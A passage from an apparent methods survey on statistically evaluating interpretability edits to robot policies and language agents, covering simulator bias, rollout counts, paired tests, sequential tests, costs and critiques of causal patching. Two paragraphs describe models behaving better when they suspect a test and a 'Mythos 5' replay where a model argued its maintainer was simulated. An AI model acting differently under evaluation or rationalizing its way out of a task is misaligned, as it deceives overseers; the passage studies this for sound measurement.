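Researchers can also estimate a simulator's bias and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called *prediction-powered inference*. They run a policy in *n* real scenes and in simulated copies of the same scenes, then in *N* further simulated scenes. In its simplest form, the estimate of real success is

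$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_{n+j}$$

where $Y_i$ is the real result in scene *i* and $F_i$ is the simulated one. The first average measures the simulator's bias. If a policy succeeds in 24 of 40 real scenes and 30 of the 40 copies, the bias correction is −15 points. If it succeeds in 72% of 1,000 further simulated scenes, the estimate is 57%.

The method needed 20–25% fewer physical trials for similarly precise results when tested with a diffusion policy and a version of π0, a predecessor of π0.5. The reduction is modest because the simulator has to predict which individual scenes the policy will fail in. When real and simulated success rates are equal, the formula above improves on real trials alone only if real and simulated results correlate above 0.5 across scenes, even with unlimited simulation. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly without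 meeting this condition. Badithela and colleagues also report a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

A researcher could estimate the effect of an edit by replacing each result with the difference between an edited and an unedited run in the same scene. The real trials would have to include the edited policy, because a correction measured only on the unedited policy would miss any bias that the edit introduces. The method therefore can't be used for edits that are too dangerous to run on a robot.

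### Simulated tools and users for language agents

Language agents are easier to simulate accurately than robots, because their environment is often software that researchers can copy exactly. An agent that edits code and runs tests in an isolated copy of a real project gets the same results as it would in the original. Errors enter when researchers replace a website, a company's systems or a person with something simpler.

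The simulator is often another language model, which writes the results of the agent's commands or plays the user. It can reply plausibly to almost anything, but it may contradict itself, for example by listing a file that the agent deleted twenty turns earlier. It may also report that a command succeeded when the real command would fail. Simulated users may be clearer and more patient than real ones, which would hide the harm from an edit that makes the agent worse at handling confusion. Researchers can check for these problems by replaying recorded sessions up to a certain point and comparing the simulator's next reply with the real one. As with robots, they should include sessions with edited agents, which may issue commands that the unedited agent never would.

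A realistic environment can still give misleading results if the agent recognizes it as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 40% of runs, the measured rate is

$$0.4\times 0\%+0.6\times 10\%=6\%$$

Now suppose an edit's only effect is to lower the share of suspicious runs to 10%. The measured rate rises to 9%, and the edit appears to have made the model more harmful. Comparing edited and unedited runs doesn't remove this bias, because the edit changes the bias. Researchers should therefore measure suspicion in both conditions.

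The replays of the Mythos 5 incident show how hard it can be to separate a model's reasoning from flaws in the simulation. Mythos 5 answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, which the UK AI Security Institute's researchers attributed to motivated reasoning. But the answer was true of the replay, because another model was writing the results of Mythos 5's commands, and Mythos 5 could have had good reason to give it if those results were unrealistic. Unrealistic results are unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the one-sided arguments that the researchers collected. A useful control would be to show the same transcripts to a model with no task to finish and ask whether the maintainer seems real. If its answers shift in the same way, the simulator is probably responsible for part of the change.

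## How many rollouts are needed and what they cost

An unedited policy that succeeds 90% of the time will sometimes succeed in all of 20 episodes and sometimes in only 16. A researcher needs enough rollouts to rule out chance before attributing a drop to an edit. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that robot studies usually run only 10 to 60 trials per condition. Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed research on robot hands in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* and found that only 70 of 113 papers state how many trials a success rate is based on. This problem is larger in interpretability studies because they often compare hundreds of edits instead of two policies.

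### How the number depends on the effect

Suppose an edit lowers the success rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The number of rollouts needed in each arm, edited and unedited, is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

Here α is the *significance level*, the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. The *power*, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting a real effect. The *z* values come from the normal distribution. At the usual 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

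For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 rollouts per arm. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

These figures are for a single edit. If a researcher tests 1,000 features at the 5% level and none has an effect, about 50 will still appear to have one. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing α by the number of tests, here to 0.005%. The first *z* value then rises from 1.96 to 4.06, and the number of rollouts roughly triples.

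| Fall in success rate | Per arm, one feature | Per arm, each of 1,000 features | Edited rollouts for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 2,090 | 2,090,000 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 600 | 600,000 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 | 180 | 180,000 |
| 90% to 50% | 17 | 51 | 51,000 |

A thousand features is a realistic number, since Jin and colleagues' SAE for a single layer of π0.5's action expert has 1,024. All the features can share one set of unedited runs. But if those runs succeed unusually often by chance, every edit will look harmful, so the shared set should be larger than the set for any single edit.

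In Jin and colleagues' experiments, suppressing a top feature in the action expert lowered the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, a drop that ten rollouts per arm would easily reveal. In the backbone, the average changes were at most 2.8 points. Detecting a fall from 97% to 95% for one backbone feature would take about 1,500 rollouts per arm.

### Sharing starts and seeds

Running both arms from the same starting states can reduce these numbers, because a hard layout then counts equally against both. What matters is how often the two runs in a pair disagree, meaning that one succeeds and the other fails. If ψ is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the fall in the success rate, the number of pairs needed is approximately

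$$n_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If the success rate again falls from 90% to 80% and 12% of pairs disagree, then only the unedited run succeeds in 11% of pairs and only the edited run in 1%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.11 / 0.01 = 86, so about 90 pairs would be enough, compared with 200 rollouts per arm without pairing.

If the two outcomes were independent, 26% of pairs would disagree (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). The formula then gives 196 again, so pairing would not reduce the number of rollouts needed.

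Pairing tends to weaken as the two runs diverge. With a shared random seed, both runs begin with the same layout and the same noise. But once the edit has moved the hand, the same noise affects a different motion from a different position, so whether the bowl then slips out of the gripper is largely down to separate chance in each run. If one run makes more random draws than the other, the noise no longer matches either. The runs then share mostly the difficulty of the layout.

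Real paired data suggest a smaller saving. *CarryQ* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of rounding a robot policy's actions to a limited set of values. Both versions ran from the same 120 simulated starts on each of two plug-insertion tasks, and each chose its later actions from its own camera images. On the USB-C task, only the new method succeeded in 35 pairs and only the old one in 3. The methods therefore disagreed in 38 pairs, compared with about 52 expected from their success rates if the outcomes were unrelated. Pairing reduced the number of starts needed by about a third, and the same calculation gives a similar figure for the other task.

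A researcher can estimate ψ from a pilot with a few dozen pairs. The final analysis also has to use the pairing, as McNemar's test does. It excludes the pairs whose outcomes match and tests whether the remaining pairs favor one side.

### What a small count allows

When an outcome never occurs, the usual margin of error, $\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, comes out as zero, which is clearly wrong. The *Wilson interval* is better for small counts:

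$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For zero successes, the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. On Grant and colleagues' physical arm, the uninjected policy stacked the blocks in 0 of 24 runs when told to move the toy. The true rate could still be as high as 13.8%. Lowering that limit to 1% would have required 380 runs with no stacking.

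That uncertainty hardly matters for the conclusion, because injection produced the stacking in all 26 runs, with an interval that starts at 87.1%. In the opposite direction, 18 of 26 runs followed the injected task. That result is less precise, with an interval from 50.0% to 83.5%, but even the lower end is far above the random control's upper limit of 21.0%.

Small samples are much less useful for moderate effects. In the π0.5 example, the policy did the task in 29 of 30 runs when the instruction included "do not", compared with 26 of 30 under the ordinary instruction. The intervals are 83–99% and 70–95%, so the negation could have raised the rate, lowered it or made no difference. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues estimate the margin of error as about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials, so a hundred trials give a margin of about 10 points.

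### When 500 rollouts are fewer than they seem

The formulas so far assume that rollouts are independent, but rollouts of the same task or from similar layouts usually aren't. On one long LIBERO task, Grant and colleagues' π0.5 failed with all 25 seeds in one consecutive range but succeeded with 23 and 20 of the 25 seeds in the neighboring ranges. If someone tested an edited policy on the failing range and the unedited policy on a neighboring range, an edit that does nothing would appear to lower the success rate by up to 92 percentage points.

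If each cluster contains *m* rollouts and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then *n* rollouts contain only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose there are ten tasks with 50 rollouts each. With a correlation of 0.2, the 500 rollouts are worth about 46. If all 50 rollouts of a task always had the same result, they would be worth ten. For an edit tested on matched starts, ρ is the correlation between the differences, so it is high when the edit breaks some tasks and leaves others alone.

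Grant and colleagues used 20 to 50 episodes per task for their main results, 5 for the earliest sweeps, and only 3 for the test of goal-restoring edits on OpenVLA-OFT. Their largest samples, 500 episodes per suite, are for the blank-instruction results on π0.5 and SmolVLA. However, the software fixed the starting state, so all 50 episodes of a task began from the same layout. The results are precise for the ten layouts in each suite, but they are much weaker evidence of how the policy would behave if the objects stood elsewhere. That is a serious gap when the question is whether the policy depends on object positions.

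A smaller batch with five seeds per task gives some reassurance. On the three suites it covered, π0.5's success rates with a blank instruction differed from the fixed-start rates by no more than chance could explain.

In the test that mixed live and injected activations, the 35 episodes at each proportion came from seven pairs of tasks, and the five episodes for each pair shared one recording. When injected activations made up 25% of the mix, four episodes followed the injected task, and they came from only two pairs. At 50%, all five episodes followed it in six of the seven pairs. The difference between the two proportions is still convincing, but the effective sample size is closer to seven than to 35.

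Language agents' results also cluster by task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service benchmark where success can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed on all eight runs. If each run had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%. The agent evidently solves some tasks almost every time and others rarely, so repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one.

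A simple remedy is to calculate the edit's effect separately for each task or layout and treat those effects as the data. Another is to resample whole clusters when computing an interval, as Liu and colleagues do in CarryQ with whole demonstrations. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, the arm does one job after another without a reset. Each job starts from whatever state the last one left, so the whole run has to be the statistical unit. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that interval methods for clustered data can themselves be unreliable when there are few runs. With a fixed budget, it is therefore usually better to spread rollouts over many starts than to repeat a few.

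Rollouts from the same trained network also form a cluster. In 2021 Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that many comparisons between training methods, including those on Atari games, relied on only a few training runs and ignored how much scores varied with the random seed. They recommended reporting intervals instead of single averages. For interpretability, this means even a million rollouts of one network can't show whether another network, trained the same way with a different seed, has the same mechanism.

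### Testing many features at once

The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false finding among 1,000 features. That is stricter than necessary if the aim is to draw up a list of candidates for further tests. Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings on the list, takes fewer rollouts. The usual method, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, works as follows:

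1. Compute a p-value for each of the *m* features and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable rate *q*, such as 10%.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most $kq/m$.
4. Put the first *k* features on the list.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 features lower success from 90% to 80%. To find 40 of them with *q* at 10%, a researcher needs about 340 rollouts per feature instead of 600, and the list will also contain about four false findings. The reduction is larger when more features have real effects, because the threshold in step 3 is then easier to meet.

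Comparing every pair of edits is much more expensive than comparing each edit with the same baseline, because 20 edits need 190 comparisons instead of 20. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, notes that correcting for so many comparisons can greatly reduce statistical power. It recovers some of that power by moving part of the allowed error from one comparison to others as results come in.

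Searching through many features also exaggerates the effects of those that stand out. Suppose none of 1,000 features does anything, and a researcher tests each with 20 rollouts of a policy that succeeds 90% of the time. For the feature with the worst result, the policy will usually have succeeded in 13 rollouts or fewer, an apparent drop of at least 25 percentage points. In 20 new rollouts, it would probably succeed about 18 times. Estimates for features with real effects are biased in the same way, but less, because a feature is more likely to top the list if its rollouts also went badly by chance. Only rollouts that weren't used to choose the feature give a reliable estimate, as in Jin and colleagues' later tests of lift height.

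Grant and colleagues ran ablations on 15,096 combinations of concept and task across the five VLAs. At the 5% level, about 755 of these would seem to have an effect by chance. They summarize many of the results by how often an ablation lowers success by at least 50 percentage points, a threshold that produces far fewer false positives. Even with five episodes per arm, if the true success rate is 90% in both, a drop that large happens by chance in about 0.5% of comparisons.

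### Stopping early

The sample-size formula requires a guess about the effect size, which researchers rarely know in advance. If they run ten trials, test the result, and add more trials whenever it isn't significant, each test is another chance for a false positive. When there is no effect, applying an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches will produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

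*Sequential tests* let researchers check the results repeatedly by setting a stricter threshold for each check. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues developed STEP, a sequential test for comparing success rates. The researcher fixes the significance level and a maximum number of trials beforehand. STEP then spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials and calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping after each trial.

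They applied it to two versions of a policy that folds a towel with a pair of robot arms. In 50 trials each, the versions succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, but STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per version. The exact number depended on whether the maximum was 50, 200 or 500, so allowing for a long experiment costs little if the effect turns out to be large. The ordinary formula gives 20 for the same difference, so STEP did about as well without knowing the effect in advance. (The 50 trials used five starting layouts, ten times each, so the result covers those layouts better than it covers towel folding in general.)

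Small effects still take many rollouts to confirm. In a test with a carrot and a plate, a policy succeeded in 68 of 100 trials in one setting and 59 of 100 with more distracting objects around. STEP was inconclusive, and Snyder, Hancock and colleagues estimate that confirming a difference of this size would require a limit of 500 trials. On three simulated tasks, STEP stopped after 36 to 225 rollouts per policy, so a single fixed sample size would have been too small for one task or larger than necessary for another.

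Graded scores can shorten the experiment further. With a success rate, an arm that freezes at once and an arm that drops the bowl just above the plate both score zero. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce a sequential test called N-SCORE for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the task completed. Adapted to an edit that may do harm, it keeps a running total

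$$X_n=X_{n-1}\big[1+\xi_{n-1}\,(r^{\text{unedited}}_n-r^{\text{edited}}_n)\big],\qquad X_0=1$$

where *r* is the score in the *n*-th pair of runs and ξ, between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier pairs. The test declares harm when *X* reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. If the edit does no harm on average, *X* has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher looks.

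If ξ is fixed at 0.5 and scores are only 0 or 1, each pair in which only the edited run fails multiplies *X* by 1.5. Eight such pairs bring *X* to 25.6 and end the test, provided there are no pairs in which only the unedited run fails. In data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated rollouts, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success and failure.

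When a test stops early, the estimated effect is usually too large, because the test tends to stop when the results happen to be extreme. Tests that allow early stopping also assume that successive trials are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out that sequential tests, too, must account for any dependence between jobs. One way to do so is to enter a single average for each layout instead of every rollout.

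### Computing time

Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors for more than 420,000 rollouts, an average of 86 seconds per rollout. This is only a rough guide to how much compute another study would need, because the total includes training more than 520 SAEs and the work ran on three types of processor.

At 86 seconds each, the 600,000 edited rollouts in the screening example would take about 14,300 A100-hours, or two and a half months on eight A100s. At $2 an hour, they would cost about $29,000. That rate falls between the $2.50 that Hugging Face's cost estimates assume for an H100, a newer processor, and the $1.50 they assume for an A10, a smaller one. If 12% of pairs disagreed, shared starts would lower the number of edited rollouts to about 260,000 and the cost to about $12,000. These estimates cover a single layer. Screening all 18 layers of π0.5's action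 expert without pairing would take more than 250,000 A100-hours.

### Physical trials

On a robot, the number of rollouts is limited by a person's time. If resetting the scene, watching the robot and judging the result take three minutes per trial, detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% with 200 trials per condition takes 20 hours. The same screen of 1,000 features would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work.

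Grant and colleagues ran about 400 scored physical trials, only about half of which tested injection. That was enough because injection either worked nearly every time or almost never did. A study of this size could not have detected a feature that lowers the policy's score by five points.

### Language agents

Costs vary much more for language agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 rollouts of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. At that price, two arms of 200 rollouts each would cost about $740. But the average covers models with very different prices, from $0.10 to $15 per million input tokens in September 2025.

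*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. According to Hugging Face, one pass through GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and reasoning, costs between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which agents reproduce research papers, costs about $9,500 for 20 papers, or $475 per paper. At that rate, two arms of 200 rollouts each would cost $190,000.

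Most of these prices cover one attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that repeating the leaderboard's runs eight times to measure the agents' reliability would raise the total from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Most of these prices are for using a model through its developer's API, which usually gives no access to activations, so they apply to experiments that change an agent's text, such as replays with altered notes. Editing activations requires a model with available weights that the researcher can run, so the cost is again mainly processor time.

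Hugging Face reports that keeping only tasks with past success rates of 30% to 70% cuts the cost of ranking agents by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This filter is riskier for testing edits, because it removes tasks that the agent otherwise always solves, and an edit may do its damage on those tasks.

### A plan in four stages

It would be wasteful to give every feature the same number of rollouts when most have little effect. A staged plan spends most of its rollouts on the few features that seem to matter. Hugging Face describes the same idea in language-model testing, where a method called Flash-HELM gives every model a cheap test and reserves the expensive one for the best candidates. For the 1,000 features, the plan could look like this:

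1. **Rank the features on recordings.** A score such as the event-based ranking described earlier needs no new rollouts. The researcher keeps the top 100 features and adds 20 at random from the other 900.
2. **Run a small screen.** Each of the 120 features gets 20 rollouts from the same 20 starts, or 2,400 in all. Features with at least five failures go through.
3. **Confirm on fresh starts.** Suppose ten features remain. Each gets 150 new starts, with one run for the edit and one for a norm-matched random control, plus 150 unedited runs for all ten to share. This adds 3,150 rollouts.
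4. **Test one or two features on a robot.** Twenty-five trials each for the edit, the control and the unedited policy take less than four hours at three minutes per trial.

The simulated part needs about 5,600 rollouts, including 20 unedited runs for the screen, and about 130 A100-hours, or roughly 1% of the full screen. The 150 starts are enough to detect a 10-point difference between edit and control after correcting for ten tests, again assuming that 12% of pairs disagree.

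The small screen makes this saving but misses some features. If the success rate without edits is 90%, the screen passes 99% of features that lower it by 40 points, 76% of those that lower it by 20, and only 37% of those that lower it by 10. It also passes about 4% of harmless features, so the third stage needs new starts.

If several of the 20 random features affect behavior, the researcher should screen more of the low-ranked ones. If none does, the Wilson interval still extends up to 16%, so about 145 of the 900 low-ranked features could affect behavior. The study can then claim only that it found some of the features that affect behavior.

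Before the third stage, the researcher should write down the outcome, the strength of the edit and the stopping rule. If the claim is about tasks or layouts in general, the fresh starts should include new tasks or layouts. A sequential test can end the physical trials early when the effect is large. With 25 trials per arm, a test is likely to detect a fall from 90% only if the rate drops below about 57%, so the researcher should keep physical trials for the largest effects, or for outcomes that almost never happen without the edit. Using these few real runs to correct many simulated ones, as described earlier, can make the estimate somewhat more precise.

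## What a change in behavior proves about the mechanism

With enough rollouts, a researcher can be confident that an edit changed the agent's behavior. But the researcher can conclude that the network works as claimed only if the edited network still works roughly as it normally does, and if the claim explains the new behavior better than general damage or some other mechanism does. Critics have challenged both assumptions, mostly with evidence from language models and very small networks.

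### Activations outside the normal range

An edit can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this danger in terms of *hidden pathways*, which are units, directions or groups of components that are inactive in a given context but become active under an intervention and influence behavior.

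Grant and colleagues measured how unusual their injected activations were. They fitted a normal distribution to activations from six LIBERO-Goal tasks and used the *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance. A deviation counts for more in directions where activations rarely vary. In layer 16 of π0.5's action expert, the distance averaged 18.0 for ordinary activations and 46.9 for injected ones, which came from the other four tasks. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that covers 95% of ordinary ones.

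The random-direction control addresses the objection. The paper reports that random vectors of the same size are at least as far from the normal range, yet with them the arm's actions were closer to the source task in only 45.5% of 200 episodes, about chance. Distance from that range alone therefore doesn't make the arm carry out the source task.

That answers the suggestion that any strange state makes the policy fall back on a familiar movement. It answers the worry about hidden pathways less well, because such a pathway may respond only to particular directions, which a random vector would probably miss.

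A better defense is that the injected activations are recordings of real runs, so π0.5 produces them, but in other situations. They are distant partly because the fitted distribution left out the source tasks. When Grant and colleagues included those tasks, the average distances in layer 16 were 32.9 for injected activations and 20.0 for ordinary ones. In layer 17, 38.9% of the injected activations then fell within the 95% range. The combination of one task's activations with another task's images and instruction is still unnatural, and this distance doesn't measure that.

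Injecting into the last two layers also leaves almost no later computation where a hidden pathway could operate. Editing an earlier layer would be a more informative test, but it would be more open to this objection.

### Damage without a meaning

Grant and colleagues also set the output of whole layers to zero. Zeroing any one of X-VLA's 24 layers, or any one of the 16 layers in GR00T N1.5's action module, lowered that model's success rate to 0%. Because the result was the same for every layer, the failure alone doesn't show what a particular layer does.

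The much simpler explanation is that the edit erased the whole *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its result, and with it everything earlier layers had contributed. When the same experiment removed only part of one layer's own contribution on SmolVLA, the policy still succeeded in 19.2% to 76.5% of episodes, depending on the suite.

Single features raise the same problem. In π0.5's action expert, suppressing almost any highly ranked feature made the policy fail, so the failures don't show what any of those features represents. Grant and colleagues found that in most layers of this expert and of GR00T's action module, ablating the feature lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more in at least 40% of the feature-task pairs they tested. In OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's action expert, the share was below 10% in almost every layer. Grant and colleagues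 acknowledge that some features they had matched to concepts turned out to encode general motor skills.

Damage to behavior is still evidence that the policy needs something at that location, and selective damage is also evidence about its meaning. Neuroscientists look for a *double dissociation*, in which one lesion impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A. The first result alone could mean that A is the more fragile task, but the second rules that out.

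Replacing the content of activations is an even better test, because it should produce a particular new behavior. On the physical arm, inserting activations recorded during either task usually made the arm do that task, even when the instruction was for the other one. Fragility can't explain this result, but the result doesn't show how the unedited policy chooses its movements.

### Removal without an effect

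A policy may use a feature even if removing it doesn't change the policy's behavior. Networks often have *redundancy*, where several components carry the same information. Suppose a gripper closes when two signals add up to more than 1, and each signal is 1.5. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both keeps the gripper open. In *self-repair*, a backup component that is normally inactive takes over when another fails. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence of such backups in large language models and warns that they can make an important component look irrelevant.

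*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that a model can still give the right answer after features that contribute to it are removed. The experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one name. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "Mary". Removing one SAE feature that was strongly active for a single name reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), compared with an average preference of 3.73. Yet after Munigety removed fifteen of these features at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the rest of the activation could easily have carried the name.

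Grant and colleagues ablated single features in robot policies and found no effect in 28% of concept-task pairs for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T N1.5, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They take this as a sign that the policies spread concepts over several features.

Some of the variation between policies may be due to chance, however. Suppose a researcher runs five independent episodes with an ablation that does nothing and five without it. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time, roughly OpenVLA-OFT's ordinary rate, will have the same number of successes in both sets about 64% of the time. For a policy that succeeds 67% of the time, roughly SmolVLA's ordinary rate, the chance is only about 26%. SmolVLA's low figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean it has less redundancy.

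A null result counts against the claim that the policy *needs* the feature. To test whether the policy *uses* it, a researcher can ablate groups of related features, or add the feature where it is absent. Self-repair is easier to detect in a single forward pass than in a rollout, because the researcher can give the network the same observation with and without the ablation and check whether later components become more active. In a rollout, their activity may also change because the robot is somewhere else and receives different observations.

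### The same output by another route

Makelov and colleagues use a small network to demonstrate a more surprising weakness of edits along a single direction. The network has one input *x* and three hidden units, $h_1=x$, $h_2=0$ and $h_3=x$. Its output is $2h_2+h_3$, which equals *x*. The output formula does not include $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always 0, so the input reaches the output only through $h_3$.

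Now a researcher patches activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. This sets the sum of the two units to 5 and leaves their difference at 1.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with $h_3$ copied from the other run | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
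| Input 1, patched along $h_1+h_2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5, so we can't tell from the output which one follows the normal route. The patch along $h_1+h_2$ works because $h_1$ varies with the input and $h_2$ can affect the output, although neither does both. This patch activates a route through $h_2$ that the network never uses on its own.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They scored each patch by how much of the model's preference for the right name it removed. Patching an entire feed-forward layer scored −8%, so the layer seems to do little for this task. Yet patching one learned direction in that layer scored 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's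 output weights discard, the score fell to 13.5%. They found directions like this even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They applied the same test to $h_3$ in the small network. After they removed the part of that direction that the output weights discard, patching along the rest gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The one direction that everyone considers genuine therefore failed the test.

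That calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. Rescaling does the same for $h_1+h_2$, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. Their case about GPT-2 therefore rests on the reasonable assumption that its layers are natural units.

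A later paper suggests a more general check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, then for small changes

$$G\approx e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n$$

where *G* is the effect of patching the whole state and $e_k$ is the effect of patching part *k*. A part can exceed the whole only if the other parts push the output back. In one small language model judging a film review, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer 3.0 times as far as patching the whole state did. The other parts must then have pushed it back by about 2.0.

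The usual training objective for DAS rewards ever larger effects, so DAS tends to find directions with a larger effect than the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. This helps explain how a faithful direction can have an exaggerated effect. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

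Searching for the direction with the largest effect on a robot carries the same risk. Injecting the whole layer in the same scenes would provide a useful reference. However, the sum above applies to small changes in a single output, and it could fail to hold when there is feedback during a rollout.

### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score on every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every *circuit*, meaning every subset of its units and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates.

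They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Each match had been tested by intervention, and swapping a value inside the network had exactly the effect expected from the matching algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's hidden layers widened from two units to five. This number fell when the network had to compute several gates at once, up to about four. A robot policy that performs many tasks may therefore have fewer rival explanations than its size suggests, but nobody can list them all to check.

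In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, with partly reassuring results. The circuits came from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They differed depending on whether the words were common or rare, and even between repeated extractions with the same kind of words. But circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance.

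The circuits seem to be different samples of one computation. Redundancy explains this, because when several connections are equivalent, a search that removes connections one by one can end up keeping any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a real difference by training small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the method detected the difference.

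Their result makes disagreement between circuits less worrying, but two conflicting algorithms still fit the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any explanation that predicts and controls behavior, or requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts outside the proposed mechanism.

### What a pass-or-fail score hides

The dispute over GPT-2 is partly about how to score the result. The direction in the feed-forward layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer reliably. Both figures are correct, but a study that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed almost all of the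 effect.

Success rates in robotics have the same limitation, since they didn't change when the bowls rose higher. More detailed measures also miss things. Jin and colleagues find their key moments from the path of the robot's hand, and note that this would miss an object slipping from the gripper if the path stayed the same. It would also miss a switch to a different object. A researcher therefore needs to choose the measure based on the claim. For a claim about which object the policy has chosen, the place where the gripper first closes is more useful than the success rate or the shape of the path.

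### The argument over "ground truth"

One position is that a claim about an agent should be judged only by how the agent behaves under intervention. Grant and colleagues come close to this position by counting an SAE feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect in injection and rollout. This standard is attractive because it doesn't depend on the researcher's interpretation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates a feature that researchers had labeled "Texas" before it answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the result would probably have been different.

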